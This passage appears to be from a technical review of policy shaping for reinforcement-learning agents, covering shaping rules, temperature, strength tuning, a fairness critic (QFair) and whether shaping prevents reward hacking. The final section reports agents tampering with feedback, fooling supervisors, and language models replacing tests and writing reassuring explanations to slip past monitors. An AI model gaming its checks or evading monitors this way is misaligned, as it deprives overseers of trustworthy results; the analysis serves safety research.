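The same product rule can steer a language model as it generates text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word, and *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) multiplies that probability by a reward model's probability raised to the power λ. *Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TReASURe in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the rule to whole texts, multiplying the original model's probability by exp(reward/λ), so a larger λ means weaker steering in that formula. The robot has only three products to rescale, but a question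 has too many possible answers to list, and *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025) notes that exact sampling becomes intractable beyond one token at a time. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) instead steers each token with an estimate of the reward still to come. Another alternative is best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence and finds that best-of-N stays close to it in experiments.

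### When each rule fails

With multiplication, one confident mistake can almost rule out a good action. Suppose the classifier also gives the path a score of 6, perhaps because the scene description mentions a broken fence beside it. The robot then follows the path less than 0.1% of the time and stands still 95% of the time, so the parcel never arrives. With averaging at α = 0.5, it would still follow the path 12% of the time. If a source gives an action a probability of exactly zero, multiplication keeps it at zero regardless of its Q-value. A ban is even more vulnerable to mistakes, because any score above the threshold triggers the full penalty.

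*Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (2018) shows how such a veto can mislead an agent while it is learning. In its example, incorrect advice forces the agent to take the worse of two actions in one state. Q-learning still gives that state a high value, because it calculates the value as if the agent will take the best action there. The agent therefore keeps returning to a state where the advice stops it from collecting the reward. SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, gives the state a lower value, so the agent learns to avoid it. An agent trained with policy gradient, which adjusts action probabilities directly, also learns to avoid the state.

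The agent and the adviser may also have no acceptable action in common. Plisnier and colleagues let the designer decide whose choice to follow in that case. Their own system, which controls the motors of air compressors, follows the agent's. When the adviser is a harm classifier, it would usually be safer to stop and ask a person, if the task allows it.

Averaging never rules out an action, and it changes the robot's policy even when no action is harmful. If the classifier gives all three actions the same score, multiplying and the penalty both leave the policy unchanged, but averaging with a weight of 0.5 makes the robot choose at random half of the time. In a long game where most scenes contain no harm, this could greatly lower the robot's score.

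A ban gives no guidance when the classifier flags every action. If the scores at the junction are 3, 1 and 0.5 and the threshold is 0, the robot still crosses the flower bed 67% of the time. Multiplying uses the differences between the scores and reduces this to 19%.

But multiplying also reacts to differences that don't matter, such as the gap between scores of −6 and −4 for two harmless actions. A designer could combine the advantages of a threshold and a graded penalty:

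shaped value of a = Q(a) − λ × (score of a − threshold, or 0 if that is negative)

With a threshold of 0 and λ at 2, crossing loses 6 points and the harmless actions lose none, so the robot crosses 0.5% of the time. If every action is above the threshold, the least harmful one still loses the fewest points. The rule doesn't protect against confident mistakes in the feedback. Capping the penalty would let the robot take a valuable action that was wrongly flagged as harmful, but it would also let the robot commit a valuable theft that was correctly flagged.

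### The effect of temperature

Sampling actions from a softmax can reduce an agent's reward even before any feedback arrives. At the junction, a robot that always takes the action with the highest Q-value earns 2, while one that samples from the softmax earns 1.58 on average because it sometimes takes the path or stands still.

The size of this loss depends on the temperature T, the number the program divides the Q-values by before applying the softmax. A low temperature makes the agent take the highest-valued action almost every time, and a high one makes its choices more random. The calculations so far used a temperature of 1. The table below varies the temperature and keeps the classifier's scores at 3, −2 and −2.

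| Temperature | Expected Q-value without shaping | Crossing, averaged at α = 0.5 | Crossing, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 25% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1.58 | 33% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 44% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 50% | 99% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the robot loses almost no reward to randomness, but multiplying by the same feedback policy barely changes its choices. Dividing by 0.1 turns crossing's 1-point advantage over the path into 10 points, and the classifier subtracts only 5. A value of λ therefore means little unless the designer also states the temperature and the usual size of the Q-values.

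Mujtaba and colleagues apply a softmax with no temperature setting. Their agents lost more than a third of their points at α = 0.2, but the results do not include a softmax agent labelled α = 0. If the base agent took its highest-valued action, part of that loss came from switching to a softmax rather than from the classifiers. The right baseline for measuring the loss from shaping is an agent with the same softmax and temperature, and the shaping strength set to zero.

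An agent with fixed parameters no longer needs to explore, so it could calculate the shaped values and take the action with the highest one. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* allows either this or sampling. At the junction, the robot would follow the path every time. But an agent without randomness can repeat a loop forever, which is a risk in games whose scenes lead back to one another.

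### Setting the strength on held-out tasks

Mujtaba and colleagues leave the choice of α to future work and say that the best value may differ between applications. Someone who tries several strengths on the test games and reports the best will overstate how well the method works, because some of the apparent advantage will be luck. Their own results do not improve steadily with strength. When they steered the base agents away from killing, the killing score was 90 at α = 0.4, 99 at 0.6 and 74 at 0.8. A designer can reduce this problem by choosing the strength on tasks kept apart from both the classifier's training and the final test:

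1. Divide the tasks into three groups, one for training the classifier, one for choosing the strength and one for the final test. Put whole games or whole sites in each group, because scenes from the same game resemble one another.
2. Set the temperature first. Compare an agent that takes its highest-valued action with unshaped softmax agents at several temperatures, and pick one that loses little reward.
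3. Decide what is acceptable before looking at any shaped agent, for example at most 10 killings per 100 games, or at least 90% of the unshaped softmax agent's points.
4. Try a range of strengths, starting from zero and including small values. At the junction, multiplying with λ at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 makes the robot cross 67%, 36%, 14% and 1% of the time, so most of the change happens early.
5. Measure harm with human annotations or another trusted source. The classifier that steers the agent cannot reveal its own mistakes.
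6. At each strength, also run an agent whose classifier scores the program has shuffled among the actions in each scene. If this agent does about as little harm as the shaped one, the classifier's judgements are not producing the improvement.
7. Choose the weakest setting that meets the harm limit, check that it holds across tasks and random seeds, and run it once on the test tasks.

If no strength meets both limits, the designer needs a better classifier or a different agent, or has to relax one of the limits.

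Q-values may be in the hundreds in one task and below 1 in another, so a single λ will not transfer between tasks unless the designer puts the Q-values and feedback scores on comparable scales. Siddique and colleagues rescale the feedback scores in each state to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This suits their scores, which measure how fairly an action shares out rewards, but would work badly for a harm classifier. With only two actions, rescaling produces +1 and −1 unless the scores are equal, so two harmless actions with scores of −6 and −4 would end up as far apart as a harmless action and a killing. Dividing all scores by one number, calculated over many held-out scenes, avoids this.

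### Several attributes at once

A designer who wants to reduce deception, theft and killing together can subtract a weighted score for each:

shaped value of a = Q(a)/T − sum over all attributes of (weight × score of a)

This is the product rule with one feedback policy for each attribute. A classifier that scores all the actions equally has no effect, because it subtracts the same amount from each. With nine such classifiers alongside the property-damage classifier, the robot still crosses about 1% of the time, whereas averaging diluted the property-damage classifier's effect.

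The weights should not have to add up to 1. Lee and colleagues impose that condition on their version of the product, which makes sense for merging opinions into a single forecast. In policy shaping, it would bring back the dilution, because each new attribute would take weight from the others and from the agent.

If any classifier can veto an action, adding classifiers makes it more likely that a harmless action will be blocked. Ten classifiers that each wrongly flag a tenth of harmless actions will together veto about 65% of them, if their mistakes are independent. Penalties can also overlap. In the text games, every killing also counts as physical harm, so an agent shaped against both is penalized twice for the same act. A designer can lower both weights or use only the larger penalty.

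Plisnier and colleagues also used several advisers, which were controllers trained on other air compressors. Their system picks one adviser at random at each step, then looks for an action that both the adviser and the agent would choose. Using several old controllers worked significantly better than using one. Random selection is reasonable there because each controller has learned a workable way to run a compressor, so the agent can follow any of them. With harm classifiers, random selection would mean checking for only one kind of harm at each step, such as theft on one step and killing on the next.

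Testing every combination of five weights for each of ten attributes would mean almost ten million tests. Finding a weight for each attribute separately is more practical. The designer can then apply all the weights together and reduce them by a common factor until the agent's reward is acceptable. After that, the designer can adjust one weight at a time, starting with the attribute furthest above its limit. Every attribute should be measured after each change, because an agent that kills less may lie more, and a total across all attributes could hide the increase in lying.

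## Shaping for consequences that come later

A judge that scores each action separately can miss harm that builds up over many acceptable actions. A delivery robot does no visible damage by crossing a lawn once, but a hundred crossings wear a track in the grass. Unfairness can build up in the same way. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who share a cake and a doughnut in every round, with one item going to each person. Alice values the cake at 0.2 and the doughnut at 0.5, while Bob values them at 0.3 and 0.5. The worse-off person receives 0.3 if Alice gets the doughnut, but only 0.2 if Bob does. Giving Alice the doughnut is therefore fairer in any single round, and it also has the higher total value.

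After 100 rounds, however, Alice has 50 points and Bob has 30. If Bob had received the doughnut in 40 of those rounds, each of them would have 38. A classifier like the one Hendrycks and colleagues used, which reads one command at a time, would flag none of the rounds. A judge can detect the problem only if it has a record of what each person has received so far. To prevent the problem, the judge must also predict the rest of the run.

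*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* uses such a judge to steer agents without changing their parameters. The judge, a neural network called QFair, estimates how each action will affect fairness by the end of the run. The program multiplies the agent's action probabilities by a factor that grows with QFair's score.

### Measuring fairness with the Gini welfare function

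To train QFair, Siddique and colleagues needed a single number for how good a set of totals is. They used the generalised Gini welfare function, which sorts the parties from worst off to best off and gives the worst off the largest weight:

welfare = w₁ × smallest total + w₂ × next smallest total + …, where w₁ > w₂ > … > 0

The table applies it to Alice and Bob, with w₁ set to 1.

| w₂ | Totals of 50 and 30 | Totals of 38 and 38 |
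|---|---|---|
| Almost 1 | 80 | 76 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 68.4 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 57 |
| Almost 0 | 30 | 38 |

When the weights are nearly equal, the function is close to the sum of the totals, so the unequal outcome has the higher welfare. When w₂ is close to 0, only the worse-off person counts. The equal outcome has the higher welfare whenever w₂ is below two thirds.

With any permitted weights, welfare rises if one party gains and nobody loses, and it stays the same if two parties swap totals. It also rises if a point moves from a better-off party to a worse-off one without reversing their positions. The designer must still decide how much total reward to give up for equality. The paper does not state which weights its experiments used.

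### Why the best action depends on the past

Suppose the delivery robot has brought 10 parcels to the east side of town and 2 to the west side, and has time for one more. With a weight of 1 on the side with fewer parcels and 0.5 on the other, welfare is 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. A delivery to the west raises it to 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, and a delivery to the east raises it to 2 + 0.5 × 11 = 7.5. If the robot had instead brought 2 parcels to the east and 10 to the west, the eastern delivery would be better. The robot is at the same junction with the same two options in both cases, so no rule based only on the junction can choose correctly in both.

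Siddique and colleagues solve this by adding the running totals to the state. QFair receives both the robot's situation and what each party has received since the run began. For each step in its training data, the program calculates the gain in welfare:

gain = welfare after the step − welfare before the step

In the first case, the gain is 1 for the western delivery and 0.5 for the eastern one. Over a whole run, the gains add up to the final welfare minus the starting welfare, because the intermediate values cancel, as potentials do in potential-based shaping. Here the final welfare remains in the sum, so the gains can favour a different policy from the one the agent learned.

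The program rescales QFair's scores before using them, so with two actions the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1. If the robot's own policy gives the east a probability of 0.8 and the west 0.2, shaping with a strength of 1 produces these weights when the west is behind:

- west: 0.2 × exp(1) = 0.54
- east: 0.8 × exp(−1) = 0.29

The robot then goes west with probability 0.65. When the east is behind, the same calculation gives the west a probability of 0.03.

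### What QFair predicts

QFair learns from recorded runs of the base agent, with some random actions mixed in. Its training target for an action is the immediate gain in welfare plus QFair's own estimate for the next state, averaged over the actions the recorded agent would take there. QFair therefore predicts the final outcome as if the base agent will continue with almost no shaping.

QFair is a critic, a network that estimates the long-term value of actions. Because it learned from the base agent's runs, it can undervalue a fair plan that takes several steps. Suppose the robot can reach the west only by crossing a bridge, and the base agent turns back on the bridge 95% of the time without delivering anything. If a western delivery would gain 1, QFair's score for stepping onto the bridge is about 0.05. The road east, where the agent always completes its delivery, scores 0.5. QFair would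 therefore steer the robot east, even though it would steer the robot west if the robot were already on the bridge. To correct this, the designer could record new runs with the shaped agent and retrain QFair on them, perhaps several times.

*QPILOTS* (2026) takes a step in that direction with robots. Its critic learns during 500,000 steps of new interaction while a pretrained robot policy with about 3 billion parameters stays fixed. This critic also learns from the actions taken, because generating new actions from such a large policy at every update would require too much computation. Training during new interaction allows a critic to learn from the results of steering, but it also means that a partly trained critic can influence what the robot does.

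### What the theory guarantees

Siddique and colleagues prove that maximising the sum of the gains maximises expected welfare, which is the average of the welfare scores from separate runs. But they define their goal as the welfare of the expected totals, which means averaging each party's total over all runs and then applying the Gini function. The two goals can give different answers, and they argue that expected welfare cannot ensure fairness.

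Suppose a robot tosses a coin each morning to decide which side of town gets all 10 parcels. Every day one side gets 10 and the other gets 0, which gives a welfare of 5, so expected welfare is 5. But each side receives 5 parcels a day on average, and the welfare of those averages is 7.5. A robot that delivers 5 parcels to each side every day has a welfare of 7.5 by both measures.

Expected welfare can never exceed the welfare of the expected totals, so QFair's training sets a stricter goal than the one the paper defines. That may be an advantage if people care about each day, but the experiments would not show it. They calculate welfare from totals averaged over 100 runs, and the coin-tossing robot would do well on that measure.

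A second theorem shows that the multiplication rule is the best way to change the agent's probabilities for a limited departure from its own policy. The result applies to an approximation based on how often the base agent visits each state, and those frequencies no longer hold once shaping changes the agent's route. The published version's cover page therefore describes the result as a local lower bound on the improvement in welfare, meaning it is reliable only for small changes. The theorem also assumes exact long-term scores and one fixed strength, whereas the tested program uses a network's estimates and rescales them in every state.

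The paper also proves that the base agent's welfare is at least the smallest weight times the total reward. For 12 parcels and a smallest weight of 0.5, that minimum is 6. An agent that delivers all 12 to one side achieves exactly 6, so the guarantee can hold even when the other side receives nothing.

Neither theorem addresses when people receive their share. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. In one plan, country A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months, and country B receives 20,000 in each of the last two. In the other, both receive 10,000 every month. With weights of 1 and 0.5, and doses counted in thousands, welfare changes as follows.

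| Plan | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Both every month | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 |

The gains add up to 60 under both plans, so an undiscounted critic trained on them would value both equally. Country B would presumably object to the first plan. Alamdari and colleagues propose assessing fairness at several points, for example every month, and combining the results. The monthly scores add up to 130 for the first plan and 150 for the second. A designer could train a critic on these scores instead of on the gains.

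### Results in three simulated environments

Siddique and colleagues tested the method with three common learning algorithms. DQN learns Q-values with a neural network, while PPO and A2C adjust action probabilities directly. Each base agent learned to maximise the sum of all parties' rewards. They compared each one with a shaped version of itself and with an agent trained from the start to maximise Gini welfare.

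The parties in these tests are species or resources, not people. In the first environment, the agent manages two endangered species, sea otters and the northern abalone they eat. It can introduce otters, control their numbers, act against poaching, combine the last two at half strength, or do nothing. In the second, it collects three kinds of resource in a four-room maze, and one kind yields reward at random. In the third, it harvests four crops that differ in value and in how fast they regrow. The researchers used 20, 10 and 5 random seeds respectively.

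Shaping worked best in the two-species environment. The paper reports these results only as charts, which show that the two populations were most equal under the shaped agents. The smaller population was also larger than under any other agent, and the total was competitive. Shaping may have worked so well here because every action is available at every step and the agent can help the weaker species without travelling anywhere.

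The table shows the other two environments. Inequality is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), apparently scaled so that 1 means one party receives everything. "Lowest" is the reward from the resource or crop that did worst.

| Agent | Maze: total | Inequality | Lowest | Crops: total | Inequality | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 290 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 700 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
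| PPO, shaped | 296 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 804 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| PPO, trained for welfare | 280 | 0.29 | 57.05 | 483 | 0.28 | 52.12 |
| A2C | 281 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 600 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| A2C, shaped | 269 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 695 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| A2C, trained for welfare | 257 | 0.51 | 2.79 | 614 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| DQN | 286 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 530 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| DQN, shaped | 287 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 639 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
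| DQN, trained for welfare | 286 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 619 | 0.87 | 0.05 |

Shaping reduced average inequality in all six comparisons with the base agent, and total reward fell in only one, by 4%. But it did almost nothing for the worst-off party, which a designer who looked only at the inequality score could miss. In the maze, the shaped PPO agent shifted reward from the best-served resource to the middle one. The middle resource's reward rose from about 27 to 88, while the third's stayed near zero. With the crops, all three shaped agents still earned about 90% of their reward from a single crop.

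Training for welfare can raise the lowest reward much more. With PPO, it raised the lowest reward in the maze to 57 and reduced the total by only 3%. With the crops, it raised the lowest reward to 52 but reduced the total by 31%. It failed with A2C on the crops, where the agent earned nothing from the worst crop, and it helped the worst-off party little or not at all with DQN. Some of these failures may come from poor settings, because the researchers tuned the base agents for each environment but took the welfare-trained agents' settings from an earlier paper. In the appendix, the researchers claim that on the crops the shaped agents had similar welfare to the welfare-trained agents and lower inequality. According to the table, the claim about inequality is true for A2C but false for PPO and DQN.

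Shaping raised the agents' total reward from the crops by 15% to 21%. Siddique and colleagues present this as fairness without a loss of efficiency. But the base agents must also have been far from the best policy for the task, since no shaping could raise the total of an agent that already maximised it. Gini welfare rises with everyone's reward, so QFair may have corrected ordinary mistakes as well as unfair choices. A critic trained in the same way with equal weights would show how much of the improvement was due to fairness.

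The experiments also lack the comparison needed to test the main idea, because no agent uses a critic without the running totals or a judge that scores only the immediate gain in welfare. The example of the two histories proves that the totals can matter, but the results don't show how much they mattered in these environments.

### What the program must be able to observe

The program has to receive each party's reward separately while the agent is running. A delivery company, for example, can easily count parcels for each side of town. The method would be harder to apply where a benefit appears months later, as with medical treatment, or where the system records only a combined score.

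The recorded runs must also contain the behaviour the designer wants. The researchers list a random action at 10% of steps for the DQN agents, so with four possible moves, each particular random move has a 2.5% chance per step. If reaching a neglected crop took five moves that the base agent never made, the chance of all five in a row would be about 1 in 100 million, and QFair trained for only 500,000 steps. This may be why the worst-off parties gained so little. Even a critic that rated the right move highly could not help much if the base agent gave that move almost no probability, because the probability would still be small after multiplication.

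Successful shaping also leads to running totals that are missing from the recordings. A base agent that harvests one crop produces totals such as 700, 0, 0 and 0. A fair agent would soon produce more even totals, and QFair's scores for actions there would be guesses. Alamdari and colleagues describe a remedy for agents that learn fairness during training. Their program copies each recorded step, replaces the running totals with other possible ones, and recalculates the fairness score. This requires no new interaction with the environment, because the totals do not affect how it responds. In a simulated shop that gave out one doughnut per step to five customers, agents trained this way learned fairer policies than agents that stored the past in several other ways. QFair's training could use the same technique, though it would not provide information about places the base agent never visited.

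QFair's totals restart at zero with every run. If the robot delivers 11 parcels a day, 6 to the east and 5 to the west, each day's split is as even as possible, but after a year the east has received 365 more parcels than the west. The designer could carry the totals over from day to day, but they would soon exceed anything in the training data. Kumar and Yeoh prove that the number of values needed to store exact totals at a given precision grows with the length of the run. They suggest letting older rewards fade. If the program multiplies the old total by 0.9 before adding each new reward, the total can never exceed 10 times the largest single reward.

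Fading also changes how the agent treats newcomers. If Alice is alone for ten rounds and Bob then joins, an agent with exact totals may give Bob nearly everything until he catches up, although Alice took nothing from him. With fading totals, Alice's early rewards count for less and less. But a designer who wants to make up for a long-standing disadvantage may need exact totals.

### What a long-term critic gives up

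A classifier for theft can work in games it wasn't trained on, because it has learned to recognize theft from a description. Mujtaba and colleagues relied on this when they trained their classifiers on one set of games and used them in another. QFair, by contrast, has learned where one base agent's actions lead in one environment, under one set of Gini weights. If another agent in the same maze took the same first step but then followed a different route, QFair's predictions would be wrong for it.

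It is also harder for a person to check. Someone who reads a scene can usually tell whether an action is theft, but nobody can tell by looking at a junction whether a left turn will add 0.3 points of welfare by the end of the run. In a simulator, the designer can test this prediction by starting many times from the same place with the same totals, turning left, and letting the base agent finish. The average gain should be close to QFair's score before rescaling. The welfare function is easier to inspect than a moral classifier because anyone can recalculate it from the totals.

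Errors in the critic matter more when the agent follows it closely, because an agent that always takes the action with the highest score will tend to pick actions whose value the critic has overestimated. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) tested another critic with a fixed agent and found that following the critic alone led to actions with consistently high predicted values. A rule that combined the critic with the agent's policy and stayed close to the agent chose actions with almost the same predicted values as the agent's own choices. Staying close limits both the damage from a bad critic and the improvement a good one can make to an unfair agent.

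## Whether policy shaping prevents reward hacking

An agent that closely follows a flawed critic tends to pick the actions the critic overrates. The same thing happens with a flawed reward, where researchers call it reward hacking. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues define reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it.

Policy shaping prevents an agent from collecting reward by seeking approval, because approval adds nothing to its reward. But the task reward doesn't change, so the agent can still exploit it wherever the human or classifier judging its actions fails to object. The protection depends on how good the judge is and on whether the agent keeps learning while the judge is in place.

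### Where the claim comes from

Mujtaba and colleagues write that policy shaping addresses both reward hacking and ambiguity in reward signals, and they cite two papers in support. In one of these, Griffith and colleagues (2013) discuss ambiguity and report praise loops, which are a form of reward hacking, though they never use that term. The praise loops came from adding feedback to the reward. The games' own rewards were sound, and the simulated teacher helped the agent earn more of them. The paper therefore supports keeping feedback out of the reward, but it offers no evidence that feedback can correct a flawed task reward.

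The other citation is to Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, who studied how to design reward functions. They trained simulated drones to drop disaster aid, cross a game reserve without scaring the animals, and deliver a defibrillator. They compared rewards that a programmer had set by hand with rewards calculated from published models, such as a formula for how survival after a cardiac arrest falls with time. Results from the hand-set rewards varied with the numbers the programmer chose, and the model-based rewards did better on average. The drones received all their ethical guidance through the reward, and the paper discusses neither policy shaping nor reward hacking by name.

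However, Rigley and colleagues did guard against one exploit. A drone that earns points for entering valuable squares can circle among them instead of finishing its delivery. For the aid and defibrillator drones, the researchers subtracted the highest score from every score, so squares worth 3 and 5 would become −2 and 0. Circling then earns nothing and delays the 50 points for arriving. This fix changes the reward itself, which is often the better approach when the designer already knows about the exploit.

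### The argument for policy shaping

Neither citation contains an argument that policy shaping prevents reward hacking, but we can construct one:

1. Training makes an agent better at collecting whatever its reward measures.
2. Under policy shaping, feedback is not part of the reward.
3. The agent therefore gains nothing by collecting approval.
4. A judge can block a harmful action even if the task rewards it.

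Training makes agents exploit their rewards, including the task reward. Suppose the delivery robot earns a point for each parcel it scans at the park gate and discovers that it can scan the same parcel twice. A gardener who watches the flower beds will not object, because double scanning doesn't harm the flowers. Further training only raises the robot's Q-value for scanning again. Even a perfectly accurate classifier for property damage would miss the exploit, because nothing is damaged.

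Advise and the deployment-time method of Mujtaba and colleagues keep feedback out of the reward. COACH is a less clear case, because it trains an agent to do whatever earns praise, even though the praise is not called a reward.

People sometimes approve of the wrong behavior. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that was supposed to grab a ball with a claw. Instead, it learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, and human supervisors approved because it looked like it was grasping the ball. That agent learned from a reward based on human feedback, but Advise would be open to the same mistake. With a consistency of 0.8, three mistaken "right" labels multiply an action's weight by 64.

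An agent can also benefit from approval that earns no points itself, because approval lets it take actions that do. Suppose crossing a flower bed saves the robot enough time to earn 10 points, while taking the path earns 5. A camera-based classifier blocks the crossing on the open lawn but cannot see behind a hedge one step away. With a discount factor of 0.9, going to the hedge and crossing there is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, so a robot that learns under this classifier will come to prefer that route, even though its reward function doesn't include the classifier. A robot whose parameters stay fixed cannot learn the route, but it will still go that way if its original training happened to favour doing so.

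The strongest part of the argument is that a judge can block a harmful action even when it earns reward. In Hendrycks and colleagues' text games, an oracle that did this removed almost all the harm. Whether a trained classifier can do the same depends on which harmful actions it misses and how hard the agent searches for them.

### How an agent selects for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a classifier detects 90% of harmful actions, about the average for Mujtaba and colleagues' classifiers. If a designer uses it to block actions and only one harmful action is available, that action gets through 10% of the time. If ten are available and the classifier's mistakes are independent, the probability that it misses at least one is

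1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

| Harmful options | At least one passes, 90% detection | At least one passes, 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 50 | over 99% | 39% |

These figures matter most for an agent that takes the highest-valued action available. Suppose the ten harmful actions are worth 10 points each, and the agent also has ten harmless actions worth 5 points each, which the classifier never blocks. An agent that chose at random among the unblocked actions would pick a harmful one about 8% of the time. With the same classifier, an agent that takes the highest-valued action would pick a harmful one 65% of the time, because it does so whenever at least one gets through.

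A classifier's mistakes are rarely independent. If the ten harmful options are all versions of the same act, the classifier may miss either all of them or none, and the probability that it misses at least one is then closer to 10%. But if it does miss them all, the agent can choose one of them every time it returns to the same situation.

The reward for an exploit can also be so large that a penalty doesn't change the agent's choice. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world for studying agents that interfere with their own feedback. An agent that did so received returns about 300 times larger than normal. If honest work scores 1 point and an exploit scores 300, the exploit still scores 290 after Hendrycks and colleagues' 10-point penalty. To block such an action, a designer has to remove it from the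 agent's choices, which works as long as another action remains.

### Blocking actions in a game with a known exploit

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested something close to policy shaping on the Atari game Road Runner, whose scoring has a known exploit. They defined dying on the first level as the catastrophe. A person watched the agent play for four and a half hours and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones before they happened. A neural network then learned to imitate the person and took over for another 12 to 24 hours of training. The researchers ran similar tests in Pong, where the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, where it had to avoid shooting its own defensive barriers.

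The classifier prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still played well. In Road Runner it only reduced deaths, from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000. An earlier version of the classifier had failed after 16 million frames, when the agent found another exploit, so a shorter test would have missed the failure.

The difference between the games probably comes from how easily a classifier can recognise the catastrophe. In Pong it only has to detect where the paddle is. Saunders and colleagues also tried the Pong classifier on an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and the classifier still blocked every attempt. Deaths in Road Runner are more varied, so there are more situations a classifier can misclassify.

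The researchers also trained agents with a large penalty for catastrophes but no blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the agents never stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty was larger than anything they could gain by causing one. In Pong, this was because the neural network gradually forgot how bad the forbidden zone was and had to enter it again to relearn. Blocking has an advantage over a penalty in the reward because it does not rely on the agent's memory.

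The agents with blocking also received a penalty for each blocked action, so the experiment can't separate the effect of policy shaping from the effect of the penalty. The researchers also chose only catastrophes that an agent could avoid at the last moment. Mujtaba and colleagues used text games to measure harmful acts that the games' writers chose to reward, rather than the use of a planted loophole.

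### Judges that fail once an agent trains against them

A classifier can do very well in a test and then fail when used during an agent's training. In the simulated world used by Uesato and colleagues, an agent collects apples, and the feedback it receives depends on the distance between two blocks. The agent can move the blocks to raise its score without collecting apples. The researchers trained a detector for this kind of tampering and tested it on an agent new to the detector. It caught every episode in which that agent tampered.

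They then trained a new agent with the detector in place. The detector's output lowered the agent's reward, and the episode ended if the estimated probability of tampering rose above 50%. The agent eventually learned a different way of moving the blocks. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector. The first test had measured how well the detector recognised one agent's method, but training against the detector rewarded the new agent for finding a method it missed.

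Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found the same problem in language models. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the tests used to check its answer. They penalised answers flagged as suspicious by either another language model or a probe, which is a classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They trained ten models under each condition, and most still learned to use the loophole.

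Judges with random mistakes worked better. The researchers simulated them by flipping correct labels at random, and judges that were right 70% or 90% of the time did as well as or better than real judges with equal or higher accuracy. The model could not learn which exploits would pass, because the mistakes followed no pattern. With 90% accuracy, an exploit earned 3.5 points if the judge missed it and 0.5 if the judge caught it, for an average of

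0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt earned about 1.25, so honesty paid better.

Random mistakes would be less useful in a system that blocks an action and then lets the agent propose it again. An agent that tried the same exploit ten times would have a 65% chance of getting it past a judge that is right 90% of the time. The program can prevent this by storing the judge's first verdict on each action.

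The real language-model judge had more trouble recognising exploits when a reassuring explanation followed the code. The share of exploits with such an explanation rose from 5% in unmonitored training to 29% under the judge. Wong and colleagues compared four language models as judges. All four had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones tended to stay more accurate during it. Exploits that a model had learned to get past one judge lowered that judge's accuracy by 43% and the accuracy of the other three by 30% to 34%. A second judge is therefore a weak check if it misses the same exploits as the first.

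One comparison is particularly relevant to policy shaping. The researchers either penalised flagged answers or dropped them from training, and dropping them kept the judge's verdict out of the reward. When answers flagged by a probe were penalised, the model learned to change its internal activations in ways that lowered the probe's score. When they were dropped, the model did not learn to do this, but it still used exploits that the probe had missed from the start. With the language-model judge, dropping answers worked no better than penalising them.

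This result supports part of the case for policy shaping, since keeping a judge out of the reward can remove the pressure to deceive it in new ways. It also confirms that a model can exploit mistakes the judge already makes. However, dropping answers is not quite policy shaping, because it doesn't stop the model from giving such an answer again.

When writing short biographies, the model learned to invent facts because its reward favoured detail. The first language-model judge did nothing to prevent this. A stronger judge with a lower threshold, combined with easier problems, reduced the rate of invention by 86.2 percentage points compared with no judge. The same changes eliminated the extra flattery that a medical chat model had learned, without reducing its performance. But Wong and colleagues caution that a judge does not replace careful task design, and they tested only one small model.

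### Training on approval instead of results

Some researchers have tried to prevent reward hacking by rewarding an agent for actions that a supervisor approves and ignoring later rewards. Like policy shaping, this treats feedback as a judgement of the action, but it differs from most policy shaping because it puts approval into the training signal.

Uesato and colleagues found that approval alone did not prevent reward hacking in the world with the movable blocks, because an agent could still move the blocks and receive a corrupted approval score. Their remedy was decoupled approval. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other.

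Suppose the robot can press a button that adds 5 points to every rating the gardener gives. If the gardener rates the button press itself, the extra points make pressing look good. Under decoupled approval, the robot may press the button while asking about the path, so the path gets the extra points. Over many steps, every action receives the same average bonus, so the ranking of the actions does not change.

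| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

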